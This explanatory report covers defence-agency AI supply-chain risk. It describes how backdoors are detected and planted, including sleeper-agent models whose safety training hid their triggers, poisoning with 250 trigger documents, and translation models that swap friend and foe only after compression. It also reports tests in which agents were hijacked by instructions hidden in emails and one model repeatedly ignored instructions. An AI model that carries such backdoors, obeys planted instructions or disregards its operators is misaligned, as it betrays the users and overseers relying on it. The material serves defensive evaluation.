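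A version from the University of California, San Diego shows what a trace can look like. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one label, that label's row has to respond to an unusually wide range of patterns, and large positive weights tend to build up in it. The researchers add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier. Suppose the sums for five labels are 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.0. The test divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the full range:

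Q = (5.0 − 2.4) / (5.0 − 2.1) = 0.90

With five values, a result above about 0.71 is suspicious at the usual 5 per cent level. This would justify a closer look at the fifth label but would not prove sabotage, since clean models also vary. The method works better for triggers that affect every class than for those that affect only one.

Weight analysis is usually quick. The International Computer Science Institute's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in a malware round, although an object-detection round took 34 hours. The detector's accuracy fell as models grew, because a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many small weight changes. An attacker who knows the method can also adjust the weights to evade detection.

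The method depends heavily on how the models were made. If the suspect model is an adapted copy of a known public model, the agency can subtract the original weights and study the difference. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare, partly because two of them can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on simple digit-reading models. Sorting made the results worse on some adapted models, whose units were already aligned.

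Even when weight analysis works, it gives only the probability that a model contains a backdoor and doesn't identify the trigger. A supplier accused on that basis could reasonably ask what the model had done wrong.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad result to the input that causes it. The agency needs to run the model, usually needs its weights, and normally needs some clean examples. For an image classifier, the basic search goes like this:

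1. Pick a label that an attacker might want, such as "civilian".
2. Take a set of ordinary soldier photographs xᵢ and start with a random pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel.
3. Adjust both to minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·t), "civilian") + λ‖m‖.
4. Repeat for the other labels, and look for one that needs a much smaller mask than the rest.
5. Try the recovered patch on photographs that the search did not use.

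The loss in step 3 is lower for patterns that make the model output "civilian". The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The calculation resembles the search for an evasion attack, except that the pattern has to work on many photographs instead of one. If most labels require a patch covering a tenth of the picture and one requires only a hundredth, that label is worth investigating as a possible backdoor target.

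This can take a long time because a model with 100 labels has 9,900 pairs of true and false labels, and a trigger may work on only one pair. Purdue University's K-Arm method concentrates its search on the labels whose patches are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with methods that search every label fully. One object-detection round had a limit of ten minutes per model, but several older scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours, so contractors had to design a new search that finished in a few hundred seconds.

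Words require a different method because the search cannot change them in small steps; there is nothing halfway between "tank" and "lorry". Researchers instead represent an unknown word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjust the weights, and gradually force the mixture towards a single word.

For large language models, the most successful method was BAIT, also from Purdue, which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment as the start of a reply and examines how the model continues. If fine-tuning has taught a model to produce a particular sentence when triggered, the rest of that sentence often follows its first word with unusually high probability, even without the trigger. The method depends on the attacker having chosen a fairly fixed reply.

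Trigger inversion usually assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it works poorly on tints across a whole image, several triggers for the same label, and triggers based on a topic instead of a word. Researchers in the programme also built an attack that misled the search while keeping the backdoor working. But when the method succeeds, the agency has an image patch or sentence that it can show to the supplier and test again.

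### What the detectors found

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score. Different teams produced the scores, so small differences mean little.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
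| Language summary round, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a lava maze, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
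| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Neither method was best in every case. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, particularly as models grew, but both methods did poorly on network traffic. The results from successive rounds can't be read as a steady record of progress, because the tasks and triggers kept changing.

The perfect score for large language models seems to conflict with the same report's warning that they make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". But the April 2024 round had only 12 hidden models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 30 per cent of clean models would still have about a 12 per cent chance of flagging none of the six. The backdoors were also unusually easy to spot, because the testers had trained the models on exact phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model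 would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" by itself. The testers later switched to backdoors that changed the meaning or tone of an answer without fixing its words. BAIT's average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 125 models is better evidence than this one round, but most of those models were also trained to give set replies.

A detector's high score in one round did not guarantee good results in another. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. The testers ran detectors from three successive image rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's entries did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the other two, though another team's later entries did better outside their own round. An agency with an unfamiliar model would need to test a detector on similar models before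 trusting its result.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Detectors also found what the programme calls natural trojans, small patterns that reliably changed a model's answer although nobody had put them there. They can arise from accidental correlations in the training data, like the sand under the tanks. If civilians in IARPA's example often carried umbrellas in the training photographs, an umbrella might be enough to make the model classify a soldier as a civilian.

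One contractor's tool, Ex-Ray, is meant to separate natural trojans from planted ones. It compares the features that distinguish two classes in clean images with the features that a recovered trigger changes inside the model. If the two sets of features overlap heavily, the trigger is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray to one scanner improved its accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent, depending on the test.

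Whether a trojan was planted or arose naturally matters a good deal to an investigator looking for a saboteur, but less to the unit using the model. An enemy who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it in an evasion attack without having touched the training data. An agency that dismisses every natural trojan as a false alarm would therefore ignore some real weaknesses.

### Repairing a model

If a model is expensive or hard to replace, its owner may prefer to repair it. Some repairs remove suspicious weights or retrain the model on trusted examples. Others leave the weights alone and try to reject or clean up inputs that contain a trigger. All of them can damage the model's ordinary performance, so TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

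Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95 to 19 per cent but lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

In the 2024 image round, simply removing weights scored 0.52. SRI did much better with a program that corrects the model's internal activity as it processes each image. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. However, SRI had trained the program on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored, and few buyers would have such a collection.

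Repairs to large language models were disappointing. The best entry shown on the leaderboard scored 0.52, and the attacks still succeeded about 66 per cent of the time afterwards. NIST's example program, supplied as a template for contractors, scored 0.45. The gap is small partly because fidelity gives full marks for attack removal on clean models, so a program that did nothing would still earn credit on them.

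Reese told SIGNAL Media that distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the larger one) was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. Reese and colleagues are more cautious about repair in general, calling complete removal an unsolved problem. They also describe earlier research on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a prompt suggested that the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In some cases, training against the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

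### When most models are clean

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. An agency checking real deliveries would presumably find them in a far smaller share of models, so a positive result from the same detector would be more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, 10 of which contain a backdoor. Its detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. It will find 9 of the 10 backdoors, but it will also flag about 50 of the 990 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is really backdoored is

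P(backdoor | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

About 85 per cent of the flagged models are clean. If half of the 1,000 had backdoors, as in TrojAI, the same detector would flag 450 backdoored models and 25 clean ones, so about 95 per cent of the flagged models would have backdoors.

Nobody knows what proportion of models have backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems when applied to models from public repositories, and that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. Criminals had used model files to carry ordinary malicious code, which is a different problem. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2 per cent of the same detector's warnings are correct.

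A flagged model should therefore be investigated before anyone accuses its supplier. Peraton's team suggests using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm the result. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and 2 or 3 of the 50 clean ones that the first test flagged. Roughly three-quarters of the models flagged twice would then be backdoored. In practice the two tests probably share some mistakes, since a badly trained model can fail both without having a backdoor. Retesting flagged models would also not find the backdoored model that the first test missed.

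Reese has suggested an independent laboratory that would check AI models before the government buys them, much as product-safety laboratories test electrical goods. The laboratory could at least build the reference collections that individual agencies lack. It would still have to decide how many false alarms, which delay honest suppliers, it would accept for each backdoor it caught.

### How little poison is enough

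Researchers often describe a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If an attack always needed 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need twenty times as much poisoned text for a model trained on twenty times as much data, and large language models would be protected by the volume of their training data.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that cast serious doubt on this. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then random fragments.

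The researchers repeated each combination with different random starting points and measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

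An attacker could plausibly produce 250 web pages. Getting them into a particular model's training data is harder, but there are known ways to do it. Reese and colleagues describe one in which an attacker buys an expired web domain that a public dataset still lists as a source, then replaces the content hosted there. Developers who later download the dataset receive the replacement content.

The backdoor in this experiment made models produce gibberish, which is simple to teach and easy to notice. The results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code or leak secrets, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion weights. Nor do they show that a backdoor planted this way would survive all the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

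Reese and colleagues cite a study in which 0.1 per cent of the initial training data was poisoned. Three of the four attacks, including one that changed the model's stated beliefs, had effects that lasted through later safety training. A backdoor meant to bypass safety limits did not last as well. This suggests that the size of a supplier's training set gives an agency little protection by itself, especially if much of the data came from the open web.

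### A backdoor that appears after compression

In the cases described so far, the backdoor is present in the file that the agency tests. But a backdoor may appear only when somebody compresses the model after the test. Compression is common when a model has to run on a handheld device or in a vehicle without a reliable connection.

The usual technique, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. In a simple version, the program divides a weight w by a step size s, rounds the result and multiplies by s again:

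ŵ = s × round(w/s)

Compression that rounds weights to the nearest 0.1 turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. Many different full-precision models can therefore become the same compressed model. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could exploit this, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to military translation.

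The researchers first trained a translation model to swap friend and foe. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing the value it rounds to when the model is compressed. For example, a weight that rounds to 0.3 could lie between 0.25 and 0.35. Finally, they retrained the model on correct translations, moving any weight that left its range back to the nearest limit. The full-precision model translated properly, but rounding its weights restored the malicious model.

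The researchers had two models translate 1,000 invented English messages into Ukrainian and measured how often they swapped friend-or-foe terms. Such a swap could turn "Friendly forces approaching from north" into a warning about hostile forces. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the terms measured. After compression to 8 bits per weight, one swapped 56 per cent of them and the other 83 per cent. At 4 bits, they swapped 82 and 85 per cent respectively.

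General translation quality fell much less. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, the score of the model with the 85 per cent swap rate dropped from 33.4 to 31.3. A buyer who expected compression to lower quality somewhat could easily accept that.

These results come from artificial messages with a narrow vocabulary, which probably made the swaps easier to teach. The attack also depends on guessing how the user will compress the model. When Dardini and colleagues designed it for one 8-bit method but compressed the models with a 4-bit method, the swap rate fell from 84 to 46 per cent in one model and from 86 to 5 per cent in the other. An insider who knows how the agency plans to compress the model would have a considerable advantage over someone who posts a model online.

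Trigger inversion on the full-precision file would probably find nothing here, since no patch or phrase sets off the behaviour in that version. The compressed model gets ordinary sentences wrong without any trigger, so a simple test with a few hundred messages about friendly and hostile forces should expose the attack. The agency needs to run this test on the exact compressed file that will go onto the device, and repeat it whenever somebody compresses the model differently.

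## DeepSeek: testing foreign models and checking where a model comes from

An agency can test the exact file it plans to run and still be unsure about the company that made it. This problem became pressing in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. By that autumn, downloads of its models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent.

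That figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main centre for unclassified testing of commercial AI. NIST has since renamed it CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". CAISI's staff used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. For a security officer, the more important results show how easily somebody could turn each model against its user.

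### Twelve times more likely to be hijacked

Agent hijacking is the term CAISI uses for prompt injection aimed at an agent. To measure it, testers build a simulated workplace. In earlier work CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework with four such settings, including a bank and an office. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising the week's emails, and hides an instruction in one of them. The result is an attack success rate:

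attack success rate = scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task / all scenarios tried

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or handed over login details.

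A ratio of 12 could mean 60 per cent against 5, or 6 per cent against 0.5, and an authorising official would react differently to each. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute rate from the full evaluation. Agents using V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48 per cent of attempts, while agents using the leading American model never sent them. At a rate that high, nobody should connect the model to both a mailbox and an archive of captured documents.

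CAISI also tested whether the models would comply with openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a form of words meant to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them and the American models with 8 per cent. This result probably matters less to a defence agency than the hijacking one, because a jailbreak needs a user who wants the harmful answer, and an agency vets its users and can log what they type. A hostile document can hijack a model without the user doing anything wrong.

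### Compared with which American models?

The size of these gaps depends partly on the models chosen for comparison. In early 2025 the network company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 harmful prompts. According to SecurityWeek, it succeeded every time against DeepSeek's model and 26 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1, while the rates for the other models ranged from 36 to 96 per cent. DeepSeek's model therefore did much worse than o1 but only slightly worse than the weakest of the others, against which the program failed on two prompts.

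CAISI's American reference models included both closed and open-weight models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed, and customers use them through a company's servers. Gpt-oss has open weights, like DeepSeek's models, so it is the natural alternative for an agency that wants to run a model on its own machines. The headline figure of 8 per cent covers the American reference models together, so an agency choosing between gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model would need the gpt-oss result separately.

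The claim about cost also rests on a comparison of just two models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies GPT-5 mini as the model that cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar results. The comparison is fair for a buyer of online services, but it gives little idea of what either kind of model would cost to run on an agency's own hardware.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

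Later Chinese models narrowed some of the gaps. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier in general ability.

The security results changed more with GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, another Beijing company. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), the testers ran agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. They had 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide an instruction. For each model, they picked the attack that worked best on a practice set, then measured its success on scenarios they had kept back. This imitates an attacker who rehearses, and avoids inflating the score by choosing and measuring the attack on the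 same scenarios.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. But Z.ai could have trained the model on those attacks, and a foreign intelligence service would write its own, so the testers also used a program that repeatedly generates new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

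GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software with no stated malicious purpose. Such a model may be useful to an agency's own security testers, but it would be just as useful to an intruder who obtained the agency's copy.

Recent testing has concentrated on how well Chinese models can attack other systems rather than how safely an agency could use them. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model released in July 2026, attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.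 The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry anyone planning to use it as an agent. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). So as of late 2026, it is no longer safe to assume that a Chinese open model is weak, or that it is as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's models were in 2025.

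### Data, manipulation and sabotage

People who object to Chinese models may worry that the user's data goes to China, that outsiders can easily manipulate the model, or that its developer has hidden something in it. Running the weights on an agency's own machines removes only the first risk.

DeepSeek's app sends what users type to the company, which keeps personal data on servers in China, according to its privacy policy. A downloaded model is a file of numbers and can't open a network connection by itself. Prompts stay on a closed network if the software around the model is clean and no agent has a tool that reaches the internet. An agency that runs the model itself also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, for which eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and red-team testing.

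An agency might run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights to protect its data, but the models would still resist manipulation poorly. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models this way instead of using the company's service, so the poor hijacking scores apply to that arrangement. As with any other model, the agency can reduce the risk by limiting the AI agent's permissions and filtering what it reads.

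Hidden behaviour would also remain in a downloaded model, but there is much less evidence of it than of hijacking. CAISI's duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing foreign systems for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour. However, the benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment measure ability, hijacking and refusals, and none of them tests for a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers, who built methods to search for such triggers, saw none in the wild.

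DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI counted four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives in their answers as in those of the American models. This is probably deliberate, because Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the party's line. But it isn't hidden, since a tester can find it by asking about Taiwan.

An experiment published in November 2025 by the American security company CrowdStrike comes closer to the feared case. The company asked R1 to write code and found serious flaws in 19 per cent of the results. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27 per cent, which a programmer would have no reason to expect. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage, since a model trained to respond badly to certain names may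 write worse code when a prompt contains them. An intelligence agency might well use such names in its prompts, and its staff can easily check for the effect by running the same tasks with and without them.

### Can a competitor's test be trusted?

CAISI has an interest in the results of its tests. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's official duties include working for American dominance of international standards. Readers in India or Brazil might reasonably discount its conclusions, and so might an American official who wants an assessment of the risk rather than a statement of policy.

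There are some signs that CAISI's evaluations are fair. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack, a result that did not support the case against Chinese models. UK AISI agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Britain is an American ally, but it has less at stake in the sales of American models. And because the weights are public, anybody with enough computers can run the models and challenge the published scores.

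This last reply works better for tests of ability than for tests of security. Several of the ability benchmarks are public, while CAISI built and keeps private the hijacking test and the two sets of harmful requests it used on GLM-5.2. It has a good reason, since developers could train their models to pass a published test, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements that matter most in a security decision. Letting a few foreign or academic laboratories run the private tests under a confidentiality agreement would help.

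Critics can also question the set-up of the 2026 hijacking and safeguards tests, in which the closed American models ran with their providers' extra filters and the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI replies, correctly, that this is how customers would receive each product. The comparison therefore suits an agency choosing between an American service and a Chinese model downloaded without filters. It can't establish whose weights are more robust, and an agency that adds its own filters to GLM-5.2 should expect a different result.

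Small choices in testing also affect the scores. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so CAISI used the prompt. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on one attack-writing benchmark in CAISI's July assessment and 24 per cent in the joint report with the British two weeks later. A difference of a few points between models is therefore too small to base a purchase on.

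A third objection is that an assessment of an open-weight model may not last, because later users can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Retraining can also make a model less safe. CAISI notes that users can remove refusals altogether, so its jailbreak figures measure only the misuse possible through prompt wording. A published score therefore applies only to the version tested, and an agency must repeat the tests on its own version. It also can't rely on retraining to remove a hidden trigger, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed.

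In August 2026, Just Security published an article that favours restricting Chinese models but proposes a single standard that any model, American or foreign, would have to pass. The standard would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment. Testing all models the same way would answer part of the complaint about bias, but the test for ideological alignment with an adversary would still need a neutral definition. NIST could write the standard but has no power to make it binding.

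### Bans

Congress has acted without waiting for a common standard. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek, or by High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, off its systems and to remove any already there. Contractors may not use it in their work for the Pentagon. The provisions also cover other developers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon can grant waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation, without which its own testers could not study the models.

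Other governments had acted earlier, mostly because of concerns about data. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred its products from government use within days, and several South Korean ministries blocked access. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that the company had passed users' prompts to a Chinese cloud firm without their consent. The Czech cyber agency issued a warning in July 2025 that led to a ban in public administration. The warning exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

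The Czech exemption makes sense if the concern is data. The American ban depends on who developed the model, so running it locally makes no difference. This is stricter, and it also covers manipulation and sabotage, but it excludes models without regard to their test results. (The Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers is not confined to foreign ones, as Anthropic found in 2026.)

To comply with a ban on a developer, buyers also need to know who developed each model. DeepSeek has released a model it made by retraining Llama, which comes from the American company Meta, and Perplexity's R1 1776 is an American revision of a Chinese model. A contractor could build either model into a translation tool and sell the tool under a new name.

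### Checking the parts

The most detailed joint advice on this problem comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which published it in October 2025 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The NSA released it in March 2026. It is advice, so an agency can choose its own priorities. The table gives one risk and one check for each part of the supply chain.

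| Part | Risk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Somebody has poisoned a dataset before the agency obtains it | Hold outside data on an isolated system and test it before bringing it in |
| Models | A model file contains malicious code that runs when somebody opens it | Accept only file formats that store weights and cannot run code |
| Software | A developer installs a fake library with a name close to the real one | Verify digital signatures and keep a list of every component |
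| Hardware | An attacker gets in through the drivers or firmware of an AI chip | Allow only signed drivers and firmware, and verify them at start-up |
| Outside services | A breach at a cloud provider exposes the agency's data | Review the provider's security and write audit rights into the contract |

Checking the file format takes little effort and has few drawbacks. It stops one kind of attack completely, but the weights in a safe file may still contain a backdoor. Another check uses a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one weight changes. If the code matches the publisher's, nobody has altered the file since the publisher calculated it. But the code would also match if the publisher had poisoned the model beforehand.

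To trace a model back further, the agencies recommend asking for an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what went into it. Software suppliers already provide such lists for code, so that when somebody discovers a flaw in a library, customers can look up which of their programs contain it. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For the contractor's translation tool, a useful list would include:

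- the exact version of the model, its fingerprint and any compression applied to it
- the model it was built from, who developed that one, and who retrained it
- the sources of the training data, with dates and known gaps
- the software libraries needed to run it
- the tests it has passed and its known limitations

The first entry would let the agency check whether an existing test result applies to the file it has received, and the second would let it identify a DeepSeek model under a new name. If researchers later find that somebody poisoned a dataset, staff can search their lists for every model trained on it.

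The supplier writes the list, however, and may leave things out through carelessness or on purpose. An agency can check some entries itself. A retrained model's weights usually stay fairly close to those of the model it was built from, so comparing them with the weights of well-known public models may expose a false claim about its origin. No comparably reliable method can recover a full list of training data from finished weights, so the agency has to depend on the supplier's records and on a contract that lets it inspect them.

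## The Army's battlefield network: a security official's warning and the push for faster approval

Even when a model's records are complete and accurate, it can be placed on a network that gives too many people access to it. In September 2025 a US Army security official described this problem in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army wants NGC2 to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one pool of data. Soldiers see friendly forces, vehicles and buildings on a tablet, and commanders use the same information to coordinate operations.

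Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for the prototype in July 2025. According to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next gen C2 ecosystem* (2025), the company had 11 months to do the work with Palantir and other partners. Anduril said it had a version running in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

*Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes four layers in the network: applications, data, infrastructure and transport. The data layer supplies every application and includes AI services that help to share and analyse tactical information. Anyone who can tamper with that layer can therefore change the information that reaches both the AI and the commanders.

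### "Very high risk"

Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the prototype, signed a memo about it on 5 September 2025. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", he wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, gives his main findings:

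- **Access.** Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
- **Logging.** The system kept no record of users' actions, so nobody could trace the misuse of classified information.
- **Outside software.** The network hosted applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

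Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access. He also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The three applications had over 200 flaws each, but these counts may overstate the danger, because scanners often report faults in parts of a code library that the application never uses. The 25 flaws already rated as severe may have been more dangerous than all the others. The backlog of unassessed flaws was still a problem, because an official can't accept a risk that nobody has assessed.

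Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with them in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if true, this doesn't answer the complaints about access and logging, which concerned the whole network. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the Army had addressed the issues immediately and that a streamlined security process had helped the developers sort the flaws and reduce the risks (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

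None of those who replied denied that the access and logging faults existed in early September. The memo seems to have achieved its purpose, and it evidently did not harm Chiulli's career, since the U.S. Army listed him as its acting chief information officer in early 2026.

By the summer of 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. *Foundation for Modern Mission Command*, an account by the supplier Onebrief, describes tests of the company's source code and running program,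 an outside review, and approval by the security manager and the authorising official. These checks address the complaint about outside software fairly directly. They are weaker evidence on the access problem, because an application can behave normally while showing users files they aren't cleared to read.

The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on 29 July 2026, after a large exercise in the Mojave Desert, and plans to equip the headquarters of I Corps next, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). It has requested $4 billion for fiscal 2027. GAO found a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no schedule of which units would be equipped each year and no estimate of the full cost. The audit covered schedules and money, so it doesn't show whether the security faults remain. It notes that Army evaluators, reporting on a test in early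 2026, still listed a review of system vulnerabilities among their future work.

### Ordinary faults around a model

Security staff have known for decades how to limit access, keep logs and check suppliers' code, and none of the faults in Chiulli's published findings is peculiar to machine learning. But each would give an attacker a way to reach a model or its data.

| Fault | What an attacker could do | Possible effect |
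|---|---|---|
| Every user can open everything | Steal one soldier's login or pick up an unlocked tablet | Copy the whole data pool, or use an AI tool to search it for units the soldier has no need to know about |
| No record of users' actions | Work slowly for weeks without leaving a trail | Staff cannot tell which records are false, so they cannot remove them from the model's inputs or from later training data |
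| A flawed outside application | Break into the application and use its connection to the shared data | Feed false enemy positions to a model, or copy the model if its file is within reach |

These are possible attacks, and the press reports on the memo mention no actual intrusion. None of the attacks requires a hidden trigger or a printed patch. Even if TrojAI's detectors correctly cleared every model on the network, a false position in the shared data would still mislead those models, as it would a staff officer. The network might then spread the error to every tablet in the division.

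Repairs also have to suit the people who use the system. Axios reports that an earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders got the suppliers to redesign it so that soldiers log in once. That is sensible, since people tend to find ways round a login they can't use. But it makes the limits on each account more important, because anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet can see whatever its owner was allowed to see.

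### Small flaws in old networks

The Army could repair NGC2 during development, but many of the Pentagon's other networks have older problems. On 10 September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, told a conference in Washington that for three decades the military had put off maintaining its networks and data "to our potential peril". He said operators could no longer postpone patches and upgrades, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*.

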